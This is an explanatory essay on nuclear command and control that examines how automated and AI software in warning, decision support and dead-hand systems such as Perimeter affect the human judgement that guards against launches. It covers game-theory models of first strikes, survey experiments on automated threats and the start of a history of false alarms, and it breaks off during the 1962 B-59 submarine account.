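# Human Judgement as a Safeguard in Nuclear Decisions, and How Automated and Opaque Systems Test It

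## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where does software come in?

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. For the threat to be credible, a state must be able to tell that it is under attack, decide what to do and get an order to its forces, possibly while warheads are landing. The people, procedures, sensors and communication links that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s, when the United States connected its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. Machine learning and language models are more recent additions, and experts disagree about how widely they have been adopted.

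Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the United States has published by far the most about how a launch decision would work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades under a requirement known as "always/never": the weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, and never otherwise. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, told Congress that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force. On why it worked so well, he said, "I really can't effectively explain that to you" (quoted in Hayes,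 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*).

### What counts as AI here

Much of the disagreement about AI in NC3 is about what counts as AI. The oldest software is rule-based. Engineers write the instructions in advance (if a heat source is this bright and moves along this path, report a missile), the same input always gives the same output, and someone can trace why. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning relies on this type of software, that human operators validate what it reports, and that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could inspect.

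Machine learning gets its rules from examples instead. Engineers give a program thousands of past sensor tracks, each labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it separates the two groups well. It may do this better than any hand-written rule, but its makers may be unable to say what rule it found. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply machine learning to enormous amounts of text. They can summarise intelligence reports or draft courses of action, tasks much closer to those of a president's staff than to those of a radar.

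Mishra and Reiner are therefore counting rule-based programs when they write that AI has been integral to nuclear operations for decades. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That statement makes sense only if the old software does not count as AI.

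### Detecting a launch

The first sign of a missile attack would come from American infrared satellites, which should detect the heat of a burning rocket motor within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missile itself.

Software compares the heat signature with those of earlier launches, but rockets are not the only sources of heat in view. A detector sensitive enough never to miss a launch will also report events that only look like one, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, says that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." Commanders facing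 short-range missiles in a regional war choose to accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For warning of an attack on the United States itself, the instruction leaves "little room for error."

The main protection is a rule called dual phenomenology. Before the system treats an attack as confirmed, it looks for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. Solar glare can fool an infrared sensor but doesn't affect radar. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body in a low, decaying orbit for a submarine-launched missile, but the object had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. The rule delays confirmation, because the radars that watch for intercontinental missiles detect them several minutes after the satellites do. It also protects better against sensor errors than against faults in later stages.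 Computers merge the two data streams and send the result to a command post, and a fault in either step can put a false attack on the screen even when the sensors are working correctly. The failure behind the senators' inquiry was of this kind.

Newer software has begun to appear at this step. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command) that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Other projects are further from use. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to discard false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would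 combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also raises the idea that AI could spot a failing sensor from odd patterns in its readings, which would be welcome because many false alarms began with a technical failure.

### Assessing it

Someone has to decide what a detection is before it means much. The 2011 instruction divides the work into detection (something happened), discrimination (whether it threatens the United States or its allies) and notification (telling command centres). Software does much of the sorting, but operators also speak to each other in set formats over voice lines. In the regional warning network, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that a single slip does not send one. During a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

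The best public figures on how much people filter warnings are old. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference, held by telephone and data link. Duty officers held a missile display conference whenever the data looked ambiguous. The NORAD commander could raise it to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference would bring in the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,622 missile display conferences, 78 of them about detections that might have threatened North America. Two events that year led to threat assessment conferences. As of October 1980, no one had ever convened a missile attack conference.

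The senators concluded that the country depended on computers for warning, but that trained people judged the data at every step and "only these personnel can direct any action." That was a fair description of a system in which people could compare raw sensor feeds with processed ones and notice when they disagreed. A machine-learning filter that screens the data first can spare operators distractions by removing false tracks. But it can also remove a real track or give a false one a high score, and operators would then be judging the filter's output, perhaps with little else to go on.

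### Deciding

If the assessment pointed to an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who would describe the threat and set out the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes the next steps. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The president then reads identifying codes from a card, the "biscuit", and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.

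The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, which means nobody else has to agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this authority largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948, though people often justify it legally by pointing out that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that a legally doubtful order would more likely lead to consultation and revision than to refusal.

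The hardest version of the decision is launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Its appeal is that silo-based missiles cannot move, so a president who waits may lose them. The National Security Archive (2019) traces its risks to American war plans, which from the early Cold War marked enemy air bases, missile bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets for rapid destruction. The president does not have to launch on warning, since bombers can take off early and submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate later. Critics still want to remove the option, so that a president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders answer that a president can already choose to wait, that no one would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. Their argument relies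 heavily on the president's judgement and on ambiguous signals being recognisable as ambiguous.

Software's role in that conference is still mostly at the planning stage. In testimony to the Senate in March 2025, reproduced in Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making." He saw opportunities to bring both into "the nuclear systems architecture", and he promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's remark, six months later, that no state intended direct integration. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was less specific. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll, opening the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, listed AI, autonomous systems and NC3 modernisation among the Pentagon's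 concurrent projects, but did not say that AI or autonomous systems would be built into NC3.

Some proposals go further. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, imagined AI that recommends options to a president in the middle of a nuclear war, for instance by flagging a target that other weapons have already destroyed. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to be used first in warning and decision support and then in targeting, where it could reorder target lists as new launches appear. They think it highly likely that this integration has already begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with the US nuclear weapons establishment on language models. That work is weak evidence, because OpenAI's partners are the laboratories that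 design and maintain warheads, and those laboratories don't run the warning system or brief the president.

### Carrying out the order

STRATCOM turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a coded order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. The crews decode it, check that it is authentic, open the coded locks on weapons that have them and release the weapons. STRATCOM's 2020 testing instruction, which Hayes analyses, scores this step by the probability that crews receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions" within the time limit. The crews' check establishes that the order came from the president, but by that point no one in the chain has the job of checking whether the warning behind it was true. A 2024 law states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. But Saltini and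 colleagues see a role for AI in routing messages through damaged or jammed networks, which people cannot do fast enough.

### Other nuclear states

Russia, like the United States, has a large command system that dates from the Cold War and is under a single decision-maker. It also inherited Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a partly automatic Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order after an attack had killed the leadership. China has a simpler system and can adopt new technology faster because it has little old hardware to retrofit. India and Pakistan give the decision to a group. India's prime minister chairs the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, and a military Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear affairs. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries keep their command hubs near the political centre,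 which raises the risk that a single attack or fault could disable the whole system. Vaddi called the way these states use AI in their forces "a well-kept secret", so conclusions from the American case apply to them only in part.

### In the loop

Officials who want to reassure the public usually say that there will be a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. In another arrangement, often called a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person supervising it vetoes the action. If that person does nothing because they are confused, absent or slow, the launch goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not.

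American policy calls for the stricter arrangement, starting early in the chain. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalled on ChinaTalk that when he suggested a line like this in 2021, people at the Defense Department wondered why anyone would do such a thing, and that it got into the review almost because they had more important things to worry about. The word "informing" extends the commitment back to the warning screens, whereas the 2024 joint statement by the United States and China covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

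McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he thought AI could do a great deal for early warning, but he wanted the launch decision to stay with the president. Shanahan worries about what happens before that decision. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, and AI is spreading through the intelligence and surveillance networks around them, so a president could receive information without anyone in the room knowing that AI had shaped it.

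Suppose a filter has discarded some tracks and kept others, a fusion program has assigned a confidence figure to those that remain, a language model has summarized the intelligence, and staff have given the president a short list of options. The president approves one. A human was in the loop and nothing launched without permission, but software had shaped what the president saw. The president can still contribute context. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation that an AI system may lack. The president can also contribute caution, since deterrence has relied, from before such software existed, on the idea that a person who understands what nuclear war means will be slow to start one.

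## Why would rational leaders hold back, and when would they not?

Game theory offers a reason to expect that leaders will be slow to start a nuclear war. It treats each side as a player who ranks the possible outcomes and picks the action most likely to bring about a good one, given what the other player will probably do. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began applying it to nuclear strategy in the late 1940s. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the version that later writers mostly argue with in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). According to an essay from Chatham House, a London research institute, he and others expected each side to take great care to avoid a failure of deterrence because it would be so catastrophic, and to use nuclear weapons only as a last resort or if the other side crossed a clear line.

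The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar case in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that when each side can destroy the other no matter who shoots first, leaders do not need fine calculations to see that they should stay out of a war. Ten years earlier, in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, he had been more critical of the theory because its founders had deduced most of it from first principles and had little evidence about how leaders behave.

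### What restraint depends on

Rationality, in this theory, means choosing the action that best serves one's aims, given one's beliefs. It makes a leader cautious about nuclear war only if the leader also values survival, holds roughly accurate beliefs about the situation, has time to think, and commands people who follow orders. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Leaders do seem to fear nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders were told that a war with the United States would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of Soviet industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to push a button. According to a general who was there, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister, "this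 is definitely an exercise?" But a leader could be rational and still care more about his own survival, or his regime's, than his country's. The Chatham House essay gives the example of an isolated elite, such as North Korea's, that might prefer using nuclear weapons to losing power.

Accurate beliefs are harder to form. The Brezhnev story comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study that collected interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers around the end of the Cold War. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told the interviewers that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. According to the History News Network's account of the study, American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and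 underestimated this fear. Two governments that misread each other this way can end up at war even if both reason correctly.

Leaders need time to find out whether their beliefs are wrong, and a president might have less than ten minutes. They also need their forces to launch if ordered to and not otherwise. Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, although many people believed that only the presidents could unlock the weapons. If he was right, restraint depended on the discipline of many officers as well as on the two presidents.

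Psychologists have raised a more basic doubt about whether people under stress have the stable preferences that the theory needs. But rational leaders can start a nuclear war too. James Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* points out that fear of what an adversary will do later can give them a reason to start even a war they expect to lose.

### When striking first is the rational choice

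A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a leader in a crisis can either strike now or wait. If the leader strikes, the other side will retaliate with whatever weapons survive, and the loss will be L1. If the leader waits, the loss will be zero if the other side was not going to attack and L2 if it was. L2 is larger than L1 because the other side would attack with its forces intact. Let p be the chance that the other side is about to strike.

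Expected loss from striking first = L1

Expected loss from waiting = (p × L2) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p × L2

A leader who minimises expected loss will strike first when p is greater than L1/L2.

If L2 is 100 and a first strike would still leave the leader's country with a loss (L1) of 60, the threshold is 0.6, so the leader should wait unless the probability of an attack is above 60 percent. If a first strike would hold L1 down to 20, the threshold is only 0.2. Suppose two leaders are equally rational and equally afraid of war, and both put p at 0.25. Each then expects a loss of 25 from waiting. The leader whose L1 is 60 waits, and the leader whose L1 is 20 attacks, even though there is a 75 percent chance that no attack was coming.

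If L1 equals L2, the threshold is 1 and striking first never helps. When this is true for both sides, strategists call it crisis stability. Submarines at sea and mobile missiles raise L1 towards L2, because an attacker cannot find and destroy them all. Accurate missiles aimed at silos and command posts lower L1. Fragile command systems are especially dangerous, because a country that loses its leaders and communications may be unable to use its surviving weapons. Blair (2014) argued that for this reason neither superpower could risk riding out a nuclear attack during the Cold War. Hermann reported in the 1980s that specialists generally agreed both sides would be safer if each trusted its command system to survive an attack.

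Former Soviet officials described some of this reasoning to Hines and his colleagues but disagreed about what it had led to. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that the Soviet posture was to strike first, mainly because people who knew the forces well did not believe those forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. He insisted that American planners had found a similar advantage in striking first, and his interviewer conceded that they had done such analysis. Korobushin said that the Soviet Union had prepared only to launch on warning, and cited as evidence that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. In an interview that Hines and his colleagues also published, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, said that deciding to pre-empt would have taken so long that the Soviet Union would have ended up responding anyway.

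General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, described the plan for a war in Europe. If Soviet forces saw NATO preparing to launch nuclear weapons, they would want to strike first with their own. The Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. In the model's terms, they thought they could measure p very well.

The model gives leaders only two choices, but real leaders can also disperse their forces, send bombers into the air, telephone the other side or put off the decision for ten minutes. They don't know L1 and L2, and nobody has fought the kind of war that would let them estimate these values. The model also assigns peace a loss of zero. A leader who expects a worse confrontation next year might assign a loss of 10 to getting through this crisis without a war. With L1 at 20, the threshold then falls from 0.2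 to 0.11.

Another omission has the opposite effect. The model includes only losses on the leader's own side, but a leader might also mind killing tens of millions of foreigners. If the leader counts those deaths as an additional loss of 50 from striking first, L1 rises from 20 to 70 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.7. This extra caution comes entirely from what the leader cares about. A machine that minimised only national losses would be just as rational, but it would be much readier to attack because its threshold would still be 0.2.

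The largest omission is that p depends on what both sides do. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Even if neither side wants to fight, each may fear that the other will attack out of fear of being attacked. Precautions can increase that fear. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on how the Russian command system works, notes that putting forces on high alert helps them survive an attack but can also look like preparation for one. When one side's p rises, it takes precautions of its own, which can then raise the other side's p.

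Leaders estimate p largely from warning systems and intelligence, so an error in either can lead a rational leader to start a war by mistake. In the Soviet Union, the link between warning and the decision to launch was partly mechanical. According to the same chapter, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order the central command post to generate the signal by hand, so he could not start a nuclear war alone. But this safeguard did not protect against a false signal, which would have allowed him to issue a launch order just as a true one would.

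The calculation is slightly different for launch on warning because, if the reported missiles are real, they will land whatever the leader does. Suppose that launching at once would cut the loss from a real attack from 100 to 95 by destroying some of the missiles the enemy has held back, but that launching on a false alarm would start a war and cause a loss of 90. If p is the probability that the attack is real, launching reduces the expected loss only when p × 5 is greater than (1 − p) × 90, so p has to be above about 0.95. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less damage a launch can prevent, the surer the leader has to be that the attack is real. The usual argument for launching before the silos are lost also depends on retaliation being worthwhile.

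### Why would anyone retaliate?

After a nuclear attack, retaliating will not save the people already killed. It will kill millions in the other country and may provoke a second strike on the survivors. A leader who cares only about future consequences therefore has little reason to retaliate. An adversary can work this out before the war begins and may conclude that the threat to retaliate is a bluff. This creates a commitment problem, because the leader would like to be bound in advance to retaliate even though there will be no good reason to do so when the time comes.

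The problem is least serious for threats that deter an attack on one's own country, since few governments would bet their existence on the victim not retaliating. It is worse for threats that protect an ally, and worse still for those that protect a conquest. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a long debate among political scientists over whether nuclear weapons are useful for such purposes. The sceptics Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence, in statistics and case studies, that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the incursion. Sceptics count the war that followed as a failure of nuclear blackmail.

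The rationality that makes leaders hold back also makes their threats harder to believe. Schelling saw that a reputation for cool reasoning can be a handicap in bargaining, and his best-known answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who cannot convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still take steps that make one more likely to start by accident or through loss of control.

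Suppose that the adversary would lose 10 by giving way and 100 in a nuclear war. A step that creates a 5 percent risk of war gives the adversary an expected loss of 5, so it holds out. A step that creates a 15 percent risk gives it an expected loss of 15, so it gives way. The side making the threat runs the same risk, and will stop when the risk outweighs its own stake in the dispute. Brinkmanship is then a contest over who will accept more danger. Schelling's threat works only to the extent that leaders might lose control, which is in tension with the argument for restraint, since that argument assumes they stay in control.

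Nuclear standoffs are commonly compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still swerve. States can similarly make it harder for themselves to back down by putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, staking a leader's reputation on a public threat, or giving junior commanders authority to launch. In all of these cases a person still has to decide to launch and may refuse, but handing the launch to a machine would remove that safeguard.

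### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to doing this with Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Accounts of its hardware are fairly consistent. Its core is a set of command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, they fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their crews, even if an attack has cut all other communications.

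American intelligence watched a test of the system on 13 November 1984, when it tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an unremarkable exercise. Blair later worked out what had happened by talking to Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. A radio station near Moscow had sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket had relayed the order from space to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched towards a test area in Kamchatka. Blair made the system public in a *New York Times* article in October 1993.

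There is also broad agreement on what must happen before Perimeter can order a retaliatory strike. The leadership must give permission in advance, communications with the leadership must fail, and sensors must detect nuclear explosions on national territory. The main dispute is whether a person then has to act.

In December 1992, General Korobushin described a working system that would be triggered by light, radioactivity and pressure, so that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". He said it was switched off and would be turned on only in a crisis. Surikov gave a different account nine months later, in another of the interviews that Hines and colleagues published. He said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger and two senior officials had approved it, but that Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized".

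Other accounts mostly support Surikov. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that under the original plan, a leader would activate Perimeter early, and the command rockets would take off unless someone ordered the system to stop within a certain time. Planners dropped this version because they feared they might be unable to stop it. A person now has to order the launch from a central or reserve command centre. The journalist David Hoffman reached a similar conclusion in *The Dead Hand*. According to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, the Soviet leadership abandoned the fully automatic system and in 1985 introduced one that relied on "relatively junior duty officers" in underground bunkers. In Blair's version, a small team carries out mechanical procedures and everything else runs automatically. However, a blog post by Rijmenants (2010), *Dead Hand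 Revealed*, summarises an interview in which Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, described a trigger that worked from sensors alone once leaders had unblocked it.

The version with duty officers has the most support, but that support is weaker than the number of sources suggests. The chapter relies heavily on an earlier book by Blair, and the interviewers worked from notes of conversations with retired men who contradicted each other about events they had taken part in. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) says that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter exists and is on duty, but that its capabilities are unknown and most other claims about it are rumour, including one that it runs on artificial intelligence. General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the same forces, has said that Russia has improved the system. He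 also said, in remarks that Russian Defense Policy translated, that it could launch only the missiles that survived a first strike, and that there would be few of them.

In legend, Dead Hand is a computer that stands ready at all times to end the world. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, alluded to it in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. According to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025), Trump responded to Medvedev's statements by ordering two nuclear submarines into "the appropriate regions".

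Perimeter was probably less reckless than its legend suggests. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and fears that he will be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow without him if the warning was true, and he could switch the system off if it was false. The system also would not act until it detected nuclear explosions, which a faulty computer or sunlight on a satellite's sensor cannot produce. Moscow kept it secret for years, which makes more sense if its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders than if it was to threaten an enemy. The United States had addressed the same problem differently. Blair wrote that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear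 explosions on American soil.

But the duty officers would have been poorly placed to exercise judgement, because they would have been underground, out of contact with everyone, and looking at the sensor outputs they were supposed to act on. They could have refused, but nobody knows whether they would have.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed in *America Needs a Dead Hand* that the United States build something similar because the time available for a decision was shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning at all. They argued that American leaders could soon find it impossible to detect an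 attack, decide what to do and send the order in time.

They saw three options that did not need AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting its missiles on roads and railways. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack looked imminent, a policy they summed up as "kill or be killed". Or it could put its own fast-arriving weapons close to its adversaries, hoping to frighten them into arms control. The second option applies the first-strike model as policy, with intelligence agencies estimating p before anyone launches.

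Under their fourth option, AI, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack, and software would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a program can learn the board game Go. They also said that they cared less about which option the government chose than about the problem itself. Two months later, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that the response had been mostly hostile and explained that the earlier article's title had been an effort to draw readers in.

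*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) adds detail to the two authors' earlier proposal. In peacetime, a newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would then run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the response closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match them to that choice and authorise the launch. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. At each step where the system used AI, several algorithms of different design would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not.

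The proposal would have American presidents think through their options before a crisis, which is a real strength because they do not take part in nuclear exercises. A president who had prepared this way would probably choose better than one who first saw the options in an emergency. That benefit is available in manual mode, or with no AI at all. The automatic mode is much harder to defend. Perimeter waited until nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership had gone silent, whereas the American system would launch on warning of incoming weapons, with no person to question the warning. Requiring algorithms to agree would help only if their errors were independent, and algorithms that learn from the same sensors and the same few decades of data may well make the same mistake.

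Lowther and McGiffin write that their design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority", since the president has already made the decisions. But the president would have decided only how to respond to a certain attack, and the software would still have to decide whether that attack had happened, which is the difficult part in the cases that matter most. Survivable forces deal with the same shortage of time more safely, because they let the president wait, which removes the need for a faster machine. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on such forces would radically change a modernisation plan that already costs $494 billion over a decade, and would require Americans to accept many deaths in a first strike before responding.

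### Do automated threats work better?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz, in the article cited above, consider how an aggressor could use it. Their reasoning follows from the commitment problem. An automatic system would launch even if doing so were suicidal, unless someone had programmed it to take this into account. A leader who turns one on has therefore committed himself more firmly than any promise could, which should make his threats easier to believe. Their later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), gives the example of a Russia that invades Estonia or Poland and uses such a system to keep NATO out.

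They tested the idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. All three used a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin has publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin has ordered his military to carry out the launch if NATO attacks. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will carry it out automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. In the automated version, they also learned that intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

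The first study, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public and stated explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, left out that statement because a real system might well include an override. The third, in October 2024, used 117 members of parliament. Because this sample was so small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each MP both versions in random order, whereas each member of the public had seen only one.

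| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39 percent in both versions) |
| Support for intervening anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO does not intervene | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

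In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed intervention under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the ordinary one. Under both threats, however, between 42 and 47 percent still supported intervening. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to backfire by making people more afraid of Russia and more supportive of military spending and Britain's own nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat pushed the answers close to their limit.

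The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain, because automation made them less willing to intervene without making them think a nuclear launch was more likely. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that a threat deters because people believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one, and that some backed down to avoid the worst case. Or the MPs may have thought an unprecedented robot threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are guesses made after the results came in. The 117 participants also each saw the two versions side by side, and the contrast itself could explain some of the nine-point difference.

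The surveys also removed one of the main obstacles a real leader would face, which is convincing the adversary that the system is on. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was, so respondents had no reason to suspect a bluff. In a real crisis, the adversary would have to take Putin's word or rely on spies who might be wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but argue that even some chance that the system is on could make a threat more frightening.

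The main objection to automated threats is the risk of accidents. A threat must also contain a promise not to attack if the other side complies, and Johnson lists this reassurance among the things that deterrence needs. A machine that might launch by mistake weakens that promise, even though the threat remains. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO intervened, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points if it stayed out. On those averages, staying out reduced the perceived risk of a launch by no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one, so people who were simply minimising expected losses should have been no readier to stay out.

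Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident may itself encourage the target to back down, so a dangerous automated nuclear system could serve an aggressor well. Backing down for this reason is rational only if intervening would make a mistake more likely, for instance by filling the sky with aircraft that the system could misread. Frightened people may back down even when it would not. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state build such a system, and they warn that other states should prepare for an adversary that does.

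An aggressor would also have to decide whether to include an off switch. If the leader can override the system, the adversary may expect him to do so at the last moment, and the commitment problem returns. If he cannot, nobody can stop a launch triggered by a false warning, which is apparently why Soviet planners gave up the automatic version of Perimeter. When Schwartz and Horowitz no longer told survey respondents that a computer would have the final say, the effect on the public's willingness to intervene was no longer statistically significant. The results of the two surveys are too similar to prove that the wording made the difference, but this fits the theory, which predicts that a threat is weaker if a human can still call it off.

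## What do past false alarms and close calls show about human restraint?

The case for leaving a person able to call off a launch rests largely on five incidents in which someone might have started a nuclear war but did not. One took place on a Soviet submarine in 1962. In the other four, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, a warning system falsely reported an attack. Governments kept many details secret for years, and some of the most famous ones depend on what one man remembered long afterwards.

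### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the US Navy, unaware of the torpedoes, found one of the submarines, B-59, on 27 October and dropped signalling depth charges to make it surface. The submarines' crews had been enduring extreme heat and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012).

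That night B-59 surfaced with exhausted batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff. Arkhipov gave only one known public account of what followed, a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive (2022) translated. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells, and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. Savitsky "could not even understand what was happening". Arkhipov said a captain in that position could have dived on instinct and then would never have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or around it. But within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the planes were firing past the submarine.

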